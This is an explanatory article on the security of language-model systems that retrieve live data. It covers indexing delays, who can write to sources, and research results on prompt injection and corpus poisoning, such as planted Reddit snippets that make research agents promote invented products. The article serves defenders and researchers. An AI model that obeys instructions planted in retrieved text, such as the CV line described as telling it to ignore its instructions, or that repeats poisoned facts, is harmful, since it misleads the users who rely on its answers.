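# Security of language-model systems that read live data

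## How language-model systems take in live data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a large collection of documents, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. On its own, a trained model has no information about events after its developer collected those documents. Organisations that use one therefore often connect it to newer material, such as web pages, company files, price lists and incoming messages. Such material is live data, meaning text or records that reach a deployed system after its model was trained and keep changing while the system is in use.

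Connecting a language-model system to live data makes it more useful but also exposes it to attack. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the central problem is that an attacker may be able to steer the answer by changing the outside content, without touching the model or the user's prompt.

For example, a manufacturer might have a purchasing assistant, a chat system that its buyers consult before ordering. The assistant reads an internal policy wiki, which employees write and the company re-indexes every night. It also reads a feed of suppliers' notices about prices, shortages and recalls, and the live web, where anyone can publish.

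### One question through the pipeline

Models are usually connected to documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the basic design. Its corpus (all the documents a system can retrieve from at a given time) was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

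Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing assistant whether she may order from a supplier whose audit is still open. Much of the work happened the night before, when software collected the wiki pages, cut them into passages and ran each passage through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The passages and their embeddings form the index, the searchable copy of the corpus. Adding new or changed data to the index is called ingestion.

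When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores the passages against it:

s(q, d) = sim(f(q), f(d))

Here q is the question, d a passage, f the encoder, and sim a measure of how close two embeddings are, commonly the cosine of the angle between them. Some retrievers use one encoder for questions and another for passages. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and the embedding of a passage on supplier audits is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A passage on the canteen whose embedding is (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores; Lewis and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10. Comparing a question with millions of passages one by one is slow, so they used an approximate search.

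This formula scores a passage by how closely it resembles the question, and takes no account of whether the passage is true, who wrote it or when.

Many systems then use a second model to rerank the candidate passages by reading each one together with the question. Next, the system combines the developer's instructions, the buyer's question and the chosen passages into a single input text, and the language model writes its answer from all of it.

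The original design was a little different at this last step, in a way that matters to anyone who later has to explain an answer. Lewis and colleagues joined the question to one passage at a time and combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages z

The probability of an answer y to a question x is thus a weighted sum over the retrieved passages, and each passage's weight p(z | x) comes from its retrieval score. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler arrangement in which all k passages go into the input together, so there is no explicit weight for how much each one counted.

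The system can also draw on information stored in its weights. On one standard set of questions, the 2020 system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the right answer. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the retrieved documents were sound.

### Five ways live data arrives

A change at the source can take from seconds to weeks to affect an answer, depending on how the data reaches the system.

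Web search at question time is potentially the fastest. OpenAI's *Web search* uses the live internet by default, so an edit to a page can reach an answer within seconds. It also has a cached mode that searches saved pages instead. Other products work from saved pages by default. AWS's *Web Search*, a tool for models on Amazon's cloud, answers from a copy of the web that Amazon maintains, and currently does so even when an administrator has granted access to the external web. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* also keeps copies, so the text may be older than the page, but each result carries a retrieval time. A system that already has a page's address may be able to read it within seconds, but a new page that must first turn up in a search can take weeks. Google tells site owners that crawling, the visit by which its search engine picks up a new or changed page, takes from a few days to a few weeks.

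Scheduled re-indexing is easier to predict. Azure AI Search allows intervals from 5 minutes to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's guide to scheduling updates. The purchasing assistant's nightly wiki run is at the slow end of that range. If an employee edits a policy at 10 in the morning and the run starts at 2 the next morning, the old policy stays in the answers for just over 16 hours. Each run produces a new snapshot, the exact state of the corpus and index at one moment. Runs can also start late. In Microsoft's example, an hourly job takes 70 minutes, so the scheduler skips the start it missed and the next run begins an hour late. If the job keeps failing on the same document, it runs less often until it makes progress again, so one unreadable file can slow down every other update.

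Connectors are programs that link a source application to the index and pass on edits. Some of them rely on notifications that the application sends when something changes, some check on a schedule, and many do both. An incremental crawl picks up only what has changed, while a full crawl reads everything again. Glean's *Connector refresh rates*, from a company that sells workplace search, lists defaults for the sort of source a purchasing department uses:

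| Source | Change notifications | Incremental crawl | Full crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confluence (wiki) | Yes, depending on version | Every hour | Every 7 days (server) or 30 days (cloud) |
| Outlook (email) | No | Every 30 minutes | Every 7 days |
| NetSuite (supplier records) | No | None | Every day |
| Public website | No | None | Every 28 days |

These defaults are not guaranteed. Glean adds that after a notification, the connector must still fetch and index the content before the change becomes searchable.

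Additions can also reach an index sooner than deletions. In its guidance on a connector for the business software Dynamics 365, Microsoft explains that incremental crawls ignore deletions, so an item removed at the source stays in the index until the next full crawl. Incremental crawls also miss permission changes. A false entry could therefore enter the index quickly and remain there after being deleted at the source.

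Event streams, such as the supplier notices, carry logs, prices, posts and ratings, usually one record at a time. A scheduled job is too slow for many of these uses. Microsoft's *Index data from Azure SQL Database* states that an indexer can revisit a table at most every five minutes, and recommends pushing the changed rows directly if updates are needed faster. With pushed data, the sender decides when to send an update, and the system then processes it. It is reasonable to expect a delay of seconds to minutes, but this is inferred from the design, not measured.

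The remaining route is memory that the system writes for itself. If the purchasing assistant saved a note after each conversation ("this buyer prefers supplier X"), a later conversation could retrieve it like any other passage, and Xu and colleagues count such memory as part of the store that needs protecting. The note doesn't need to be crawled before the system can use it, so the delay lasts until the system next reads the note. That could be at the next message or in a conversation months later, so there is no typical delay.

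### How this differs from training

Unlike live data, training data is collected only up to a set date (April 2023 for one version of GPT-4, according to Zou and colleagues), and training spreads its influence across the model's weights. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge held in the weights is expensive to update and that its provenance is hard to trace. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who wrote it, when it changed and how it reached the system.

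Live data can change a system's answers without changing the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage, since operators can update what the system knows by replacing the index instead of retraining. It also helps attackers, who can corrupt an index if they find a way to add a document. Corrupting a model through its training data requires access to the training of the model or the retriever, which Zou and colleagues consider difficult when a large company supplies both. Auditing live data also differs from auditing a training set, because a system can pass every test one day and give a different answer the next with the same model. However, operators can remove a bad document from an index, whereas they cannot simply delete a sentence from the weights.

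### Planted instructions and planted facts

Hostile live data does its work in one of two ways.

Prompt injection is text in the data that the model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

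In knowledge poisoning, an attacker places false or slanted statements in the corpus so that the model repeats them as facts. In an example from Zou and colleagues, planted passages lead the system to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. The model is following its developer's instruction to answer from the documents, and the passages need not contain any commands that a filter could detect. Researchers have put far more work into poisoning the corpus than into protecting it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 focus mainly on the corpus, compared with 4 of the 56 defence papers.

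The term prompt injection dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was a user typing into the system directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the indirect form, in which a third party plants the text where the system is likely to read it. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and showed that text on a web page could influence the model even when it was invisible to the person viewing the page. They also listed other routes, including emails sent to an assistant, instructions hidden in images, and text that users copy from a hostile site and paste in. The indirect form is the main concern for the purchasing assistant, because a supplier might have much more reason to attack it than its buyers, who have little.

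### Why the model has no firm boundary

Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. A 1980s standard moved the signals to a separate channel, which stopped this. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Developers can now send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

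A language model receives the developer's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages as one sequence, with no separate channel for any of them. It processes every part of that sequence in the same way to predict what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can manipulate it into misusing.

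Developers label which text comes from the user and which from a tool such as a web search. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give direct evidence of why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate whose text the model is processing. They trained the classifiers on identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. In a test on a conversation about gardening, text in the style of the model's own reasoning got a reasoning score of 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every line carried the user's label. The labels had little effect compared with the style. The detailed case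 study used one open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. This suggests that the purchasing assistant can mistake a sentence on a supplier's website for a buyer's request if it sounds like one.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a more general limit. Suppose an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

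P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer is wrong at least 1% of the time. At the model's input some overlap is certain, because a word like "the" gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where a representation also depends on the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, so a good deal rests on measurements like those of Ye and colleagues. The theorem rules out a guarantee from inside the model. It doesn't say how often attacks succeed, and a well-trained model could still resist most of them.

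The proof also does not cover designs that put the boundary somewhere else, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which parts of the input can influence which computations, or an ordinary program outside the model that decides which actions to allow. If the purchasing assistant could place orders, such a program could enforce a spending limit regardless of any instructions the model read on a web page. The limit would not stop the assistant from reading a false price in a supplier notice and repeating it to a buyer.

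## Finding out who can write to the sources

The first step in securing a system that reads live data is an inventory of its sources. For each one, the inventory records who can add or change text, how soon a change reaches the model, and how long the model can go on reading text that someone has already removed at the source. For the purchasing assistant it might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | How soon an edit reaches the model | How long removed text can stay |
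|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wiki | Any employee | After the next nightly run | One more night if the index tracks deletions, otherwise indefinitely |
| Supplier notices | Any supplier with access to the feed | Probably seconds to minutes | Until someone deletes the indexed copy |
| Suppliers' websites | The supplier and whoever maintains its site | Seconds if the search service holds no copy, otherwise 30 minutes to a day or more | 30 minutes to a day or more, occasionally over a week |
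| Forums, video sites, Wikipedia | Almost anyone | As above for a known page, hours to weeks for a new one | As above, counted from the moderator's deletion |
| Notes the assistant saves | Anyone whose words end up in a note | The next time the assistant reads the note | Until someone deletes the note |

### Who can write, and how easily

People without edit rights can often get text into a source. If a buyer pastes a supplier's email into the wiki, the supplier has in effect written to the wiki, even though the access settings list only employees.

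Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, proposed a scale of how hard it is to get text published on different kinds of website. The barrier is low for social platforms and self-owned sites, medium for news organisations and companies, and high for universities and governments. A separate class, called primary, covers the official site of the organisation that the question is about. They built the scale for questions about political parties, and the primary class needs some care in purchasing, because a supplier's own site is the primary source on its prices and recalls, but the supplier also has the most to gain from slanting that information.

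The amount of low-barrier text that reaches the model depends heavily on the search service, so an inventory of sources made for one provider may be wrong for another. When Mochizuki and Noguchi asked models about the positions of American and Japanese parties, GPT-5 took at most 0.1% of its citations from low-barrier sites, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12.9% for the US and 17.2% for Japan.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what a new user has to do to post on 22 publishing platforms connected to domains that AI search services cite. On 15 of them, both opening an account and posting had low or medium barriers. On 18, review took minutes or there was no visible review. They also found that the place of publication could matter more than the number of posts. On a platform that a service already cited frequently, one article had more effect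 on citations than over 20 matched posts on a rarely cited platform, and a self-hosted blog with 40 posts remained uncited after a week. This helps a defender somewhat, because the writable sites that deserve most attention are the ones the system already cites.

### How soon an edit arrives, and how long it stays

A live web search can return old text. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites and logged every request to their servers. They asked AI search services about the pages, changed the pages and asked again. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept copies of fetched pages and used a copy fetched for one customer to answer another. OpenAI's answers began to show the new version about 30 minutes after a change, while Anthropic's and xAI's could show the old one for a day or more. So an edit can reach an answer within seconds only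 if the service has no earlier copy of the page.

A second test used public data feeds whose values only go up, so the value in an answer shows how old the data is. On most of these feeds, the data in the median answer was almost current for Google, about one hour old for OpenAI, eight for xAI and eleven for Anthropic. On one feed, most of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than ten days old.

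This delay slows attacks and corrections equally. If a moderator deletes a false recall notice at noon, the purchasing assistant may still be repeating it the next morning. The site's owner can do little about that, because the services largely ignore the header that websites use to limit how long others may reuse a copy, although Anthropic did respect the strictest setting on the test sites from mid-October 2026. A server log showing that a service fetched the corrected page doesn't prove that its answers have changed either. In about 60% of the follow-up questions after a change, OpenAI's service fetched the new version but still answered from the old one.

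Anthropic's API shows retrieval times and lets a developer request a fresh copy. Chen and colleagues found neither feature for OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI advises against using its offline search, which works from stored pages, for any task that needs proof that a source was current when the system answered.

Inside the company, the usual problem is that deletions never reach the index. According to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*, its indexer detects changed files by default but not deleted ones, so a deleted file leaves an orphaned entry that users can still find. To prevent this, staff can use a "soft delete", in which they mark the file as deleted, let the indexer remove the entry, and only then delete the file. The soft-delete policy has to be in place before the indexer's first run. If it is added later, documents deleted earlier stay in the index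 even after the indexer is reset, and Microsoft suggests building a new index. For the purchasing assistant, one quick check would be to publish a harmless test page on the wiki, delete it, and ask about it after the next nightly run.

### How far one edit reaches

The inventory shows who can change a page, but not how many answers the change would affect. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), a group at Cornell Tech, measured this for deep-research agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. These agents split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. The study covered three open agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) and two commercial ones (OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research).

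The study used 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling an internet contract, antivirus software, cryptocurrency, dating apps and brunch in Detroit. Within a topic, most questions were rephrasings of one to three originals. The topics were chosen because people rely on other users' advice about them and someone could gain from manipulation, so the results do not describe web questions in general.

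User-generated pages, meaning pages on Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and five similar platforms, made up 16.7% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. Reddit alone supplied more than half of these. But an attacker gains little from a page that turns up for a single question, so Zhang and colleagues also measured recurrence, the fraction of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page:

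ρ(u) = (questions in the topic for which the agent retrieves page u) / (all questions in the topic)

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, which gives ρ = 11/11 = 1. Anyone able to change the text on that page could have influenced every answer on the topic. For a commercial agent, only the citations are visible, so the same calculation gives a lower bound on ρ. Gemini cited one video about cancelling an internet contract in its answers to 19 of 33 questions, so ρ was at least 0.58.

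Each open agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions in at least 10 of the 11 topics. The number of these recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 for cancelling an internet contract and one for weight-loss supplements. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a single edit to one of those pages could reach users of both.

Next came the attack. Zhang and colleagues did not post anything on the web. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and, whenever a target page came up, added a short text recommending an invented product, service or business. If the search didn't return the page, nothing happened. They counted a run as exposed if the agent received the altered page, and as a mention if the final report named the invented entity. No report named it without exposure, so

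Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

With one altered page per topic, Co-STORM was exposed to the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the nonexistent entity in 50.6% of those. It therefore promoted the entity in 30.7% of all reports (0.606 × 0.506).

In the main test, the agents received only search snippets, the extracts of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result. The open agents normally get only snippets from Reddit because it blocks their simple page requests. The planted text was about 13 words long. In a further test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of planted text at the end.

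| What the agent read | Pages altered | Agent | Exposure | Mention, if exposed | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 1 | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Snippets | 1 | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Snippets | 1 | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Snippets | 3 | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Snippets | 3 | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| Snippets | 3 | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
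| Full threads | 3 | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| Full threads | 3 | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| Full threads | 3 | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe their best-known figure, 38–51%, inconsistently. The abstract gives it as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but the introduction and results table give it as the share that mentioned the entity, counting only exposed runs. Across all runs with one altered snippet, 22–37% of reports mentioned the entity and 34–61% cited the altered page. The abstract also gives 30–53% for poisoning an entire subreddit (a Reddit forum), but this range matches the mention rates among exposed runs in the test with three full threads.

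Zhang and colleagues conclude that full pages dilute the attack without neutralising it, but they compare three altered threads with one altered snippet. When three pages are altered in both cases, the conditional rate is 9 to 12 percentage points lower for full threads than for snippets, so the dilution is larger than their comparison suggests. Their conclusion still holds, because reports named the invented entity in 18–31% of all runs even though the planted words made up at most 3.9% of the retrieved text.

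Two design choices could skew the results in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues always put the planted text last on the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, and a real attacker might manage a better position. But they also picked their target pages from the agents' own search logs for these same questions. An outsider would have to guess the best page from ordinary searches and would probably miss it some of the time.

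The results also depended on the agents' design. Co-STORM put every snippet it received into its store of findings, so it cited the altered page in every exposed run. OmniThink keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing, and it mentioned the entity least often. The subject mattered too. Among exposed runs, an invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. The samples are small, sometimes around ten runs, and don't show why a model accepts one planted passage and not another.

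### A test with fake supplements

After a draft of the study appeared, moderators of a Reddit biohacking forum reported that companies were already planting posts for chatbots to pick up (404 Media, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Zhang and colleagues then collected 460 questions from real Reddit posts about supplements with little evidence behind them, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a nonexistent compound.

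The altered text reached the agent in 99 of the 460 runs (21.5%). The agent cited it in 97 of these, and 46 final reports named the compound, which is 46.5% of the exposed runs and 10% of all runs. Once exposed, Co-STORM was nearly as easy to influence as in the main test, where the conditional rate was 50.6%. The overall rate was a third of the main test's because the altered text reached the agent a third as often. These questions were much more varied than the main test's eleven phrasings of one request, so fewer of them led to an altered page. The 10% rate is probably closer to what an attacker could expect from the public's real questions, while the main test is a better guide to a system whose users keep asking about the same few things, as a purchasing department arguably does.

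### Three defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to drop user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM by blocking eight platforms, which prevents the attack from using any page on them. The agent did not search more to make up for the loss. Its average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and its citations from 14.9 to 12.9. Report quality, which another language model scored from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

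Zhang and colleagues say that blocking degrades the reports, but the losses they measured are very small. They argue that their scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and would barely change if first-hand experience disappeared from the reports. That's plausible, and it means that nobody has yet measured how much blocking harms the reports. For the purchasing assistant, the harm may well be small on questions about prices, audits and recalls, where buyers have better sources than forums, and larger on questions such as whether a supplier's pumps last. The blocklist also doesn't protect against writable sites that are not on it.

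Screening the retrieved text is less drastic. Having a language model judge each user-generated snippet would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and judging every retrieved page would add 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures but did not test whether such a screen detects planted text. They did test three statistical filters that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. Such filters can catch the garbled passages that some automated attacks produce, but here the planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts, so they would tend to discard the genuine ones. Even if the filters were reversed to flag the more fluent text, the best of the three would rank a planted snippet as more suspicious than a clean one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other filters for incoming data may do better.

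The last defence checks the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found them more alike (average similarity of 0.86–0.89 on one measure) than clean reports on different questions from the same topic (0.72–0.80). They conclude that such a check cannot detect the attack. But their baseline makes the attack look harder to detect, since two reports on one question should resemble each other more than reports on two questions. Comparing repeated clean runs of the same question would have been fairer. This flaw may not matter in practice, because an operator rarely has a report known to be clean to compare with. The check removes no sources, so it does not directly reduce report quality.

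### What the study leaves open

Zhang and colleagues only analysed which sources the commercial agents cited, because attacking the agents would have meant planting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 such pages for more than one question in a topic, so it meets the precondition for the attack, but the attack's success rate against it is unknown. OpenAI's low figure is encouraging, but an agent can be influenced by a page without citing it.

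The simulation also left out the time a search engine takes to index a real post and the chance that a moderator deletes it first. Liu and colleagues filled part of this gap by publishing posts about an invented concept on real platforms. Eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within a week, the fastest after about 24 hours and the slowest after more than five days. However, no other page mentioned the concept, whereas a false claim about a well-known supplier would compete with many other pages.

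### Many searches, few independent sources

An agent that runs dozens of searches may still be easy to fool, judging by the recurrence figures and the concentration of citations on a few domains, because the other pages it finds may not outweigh a bad one. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of a service's citations. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a Gini index of 0.68 for citations by four AI search engines, on a scale where 0 means every cited domain gets an equal share and 1 means a single domain gets everything.

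Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, found little overlap in sources when they gave Google's deep-research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. Each report cited about 79 pages, and the typical pair of reports had only one or two in common. An attacker who altered one page would have reached few of those reports. The results may differ from Cornell's because this was a single, very open question, while the Cornell questions were narrow and had a few obvious pages to consult. How often the same pages recur seems to depend on the topic, so an operator has to measure it on its own users' questions.

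The manufacturer could group its buyers' usual questions by topic, log which pages the assistant retrieves for each topic, and calculate ρ for every page. The pages to block, replace or watch first are those that have a high ρ and can be edited by outsiders.

Telling the agent to search more is unlikely to help. In a test of 14 models, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that deeper searching made the cited claims less accurate, even though the links still worked and pointed to relevant pages. Restricting the search to named domains is more promising, and OpenAI lets developers list up to 100. But this control is coarse, since allowing a forum's domain lets in posts from anyone with an account there.

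Different addresses can also have the same author. Liu and colleagues paid $14 for 13 posts about an invented research topic, and the seller spread them over five platforms in 28 minutes. An agent that counted links would have counted this one source as 13. If the purchasing assistant is checking whether a supplier passed its safety audit, the supplier's website, a trade-press article based on its press release and an enthusiastic forum post may all come from the supplier. The auditor's register would be a second source, provided the supplier cannot edit it.

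## How injected content changes an answer

An attacker who can write to a source can change an answer only if two conditions hold. The system must retrieve the planted passage when someone asks the question, and the model must then answer from it instead of from the other passages or its own knowledge. Zou and colleagues named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition when they introduced their PoisonedRAG attack in 2024. An attack's success rate is therefore the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance that the model then gives the attacker's answer, as with exposure and mention in the Cornell test of research agents.

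Zou and colleagues also tried cruder kinds of planted text, which show what happens when one condition fails. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set, and added five texts for each to a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, the retriever gave the top five passages to PaLM 2, a Google model of the time.

| Planted text | Share of the five places it filled | Attack success rate |
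|---|---|---|
| The question, with nothing added | 100% | 3% |
| Text tuned only to force the model's answer | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by a false statement (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

Copies of the question filled every place but changed almost no answers, because they gave the model no false answer to repeat. The false statement often changed the answer even when it filled only half the places. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each combine several facts, the false statement alone filled 99% of the places and changed the answer every time. A filter that looks for passages repeating the user's question would have missed the false statement.

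### What gets a passage retrieved

If a system retrieves five passages, a planted passage only has to score higher than the fifth-best genuine one to be included. A large corpus therefore offers little protection. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a Wikipedia copy of 21 million passages, it succeeded for 94–100% of the questions. The number of genuine passages that closely match the question matters more than the size of the corpus, and there may be hardly any on a thinly covered subject (a data void).

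An attacker who targets a particular question does not need to know its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA, and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions. Attacks on an agent that wrote its own search queries succeeded less often, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the same three sets. Many attacks do not depend on particular questions. Of the 64 attack papers Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 describe attacks aimed either at questions the attacker cannot know in advance, such as anything users may later ask about a given company, or at extracting unknown private records.

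Once a passage is among those the model reads, its rank seems to matter less than its content. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their attack with PoisonedRAG, allowing each one planted passage per question. On Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. Yet, depending on the model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 30–46% of questions and ToxicRAG on 86–91%. The ranking figures are rough because they also count passages planted for other questions.

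### What makes the model use it

Adding genuine passages reduces the effect of planted ones, but slowly. Zou and colleagues planted five passages and gave GPT-3.5 only five to read. It gave the false answer to 89–98% of the questions, depending on the question set. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, reran the attack on the same model with 50 passages, at least 45 of them genuine. The attack still succeeded for 67% of the questions on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 64% on MS-MARCO. Many of the extra passages probably had little to do with the question, so they would not have contradicted the false ones.

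Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, tested a false document against documents that directly contradicted it. They chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, so the false answers also contradicted the model's own knowledge. They made each false document by changing the correct answer in a genuine one, then mixed in enough documents with the correct answer to make up half, two thirds or three quarters of the total. They also tried a version of the false document with a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

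| Correct documents per false one | Model | Success, plain false document | Success, with endorsement and recent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% |
| 1 | GPT-4 | 41.1% | 55.4% |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 2 | GPT-3.5 | 14.5% | 52.1% |
| 2 | GPT-4 | 16.2% | 40.2% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | GPT-4 | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 2.5% | 46.1% |

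A plain false document placed alongside three correct ones succeeded in only 9% of cases on average. Adding the endorsement and date raised this to 45%. Chang and colleagues always added both, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase came from the date.

A model's own knowledge is also weak protection. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They first asked models about them without documents, then repeated the questions with one genuine but outdated document. They counted only answers that had been right and became wrong:

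P = (right without a document, wrong with the outdated one) / (right without a document)

For two small open models on medical questions, P was 30% and 37%. It rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Developers of retrieval systems often include such an instruction to stop the model from making things up. Even GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

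A model can't check most live data against what it learned in training. A supplier's current price or bank account number is unlikely to be in its weights, so if one passage gives a false value, only the other passages can contradict it.

### From five passages to one

The earliest of these attacks needed about five planted passages per question. Later ones need only one, so a single wiki edit or supplier notice may be enough. The table gives each study's results as that study measured them, with the range across the models it tested. Corpus sizes are listed in the same order as the three question sets.

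| Attack | Planted passages per question | Genuine passages in the corpora | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (2024) | 5 | 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million | 88–97% | 93–99% | 89–96% |
| AuthChain (2025) | 1 | The same full corpora | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
| ToxicRAG (2026) | 1 | 115–127, 200 and 9,139 | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG's results cover eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. Chang and colleagues tested their attack, AuthChain, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over the six models, it succeeded for 77.8% of questions in Natural Questions, 87.0% in HotpotQA and 81.5% in MS-MARCO. Lu and colleagues used four small models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

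ToxicRAG used very small corpora. Lu and colleagues indexed mainly the genuine passages that belonged to their 100 questions, then added 100 planted ones. On Natural Questions, planted passages made up 44–47% of the index and about the same share of what the model read. The MS-MARCO result is more informative because planted passages were only about 1% of that index. The system retrieved a planted passage for 66% of the MS-MARCO questions, and the attack succeeded for 61–63%. Most of the attack's failures on MS-MARCO were therefore probably retrieval failures, and the model nearly always gave the false answer once it had the planted passage.

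AuthChain's figures look high for a different reason. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, reran the attack on the full corpora with Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 58% of questions in Natural Questions, 63% in HotpotQA and 33% in MS-MARCO, whereas Chang and colleagues had reported 76%, 85% and 79% with the similar Llama 3 8B. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Chang and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the output, even if the model rejected it, while Zhao and colleagues had another model judge whether the output endorsed the false answer. PoisonedRAG with a single passage succeeded less often than AuthChain, at 34%, 33% and 14%.

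Zhao and colleagues' own one-passage attack reached 82%, 82% and 40%. So one well-written passage can often change an answer in a corpus of millions, but the rate depends so much on the questions, the model and the scoring that no single figure applies to other systems.

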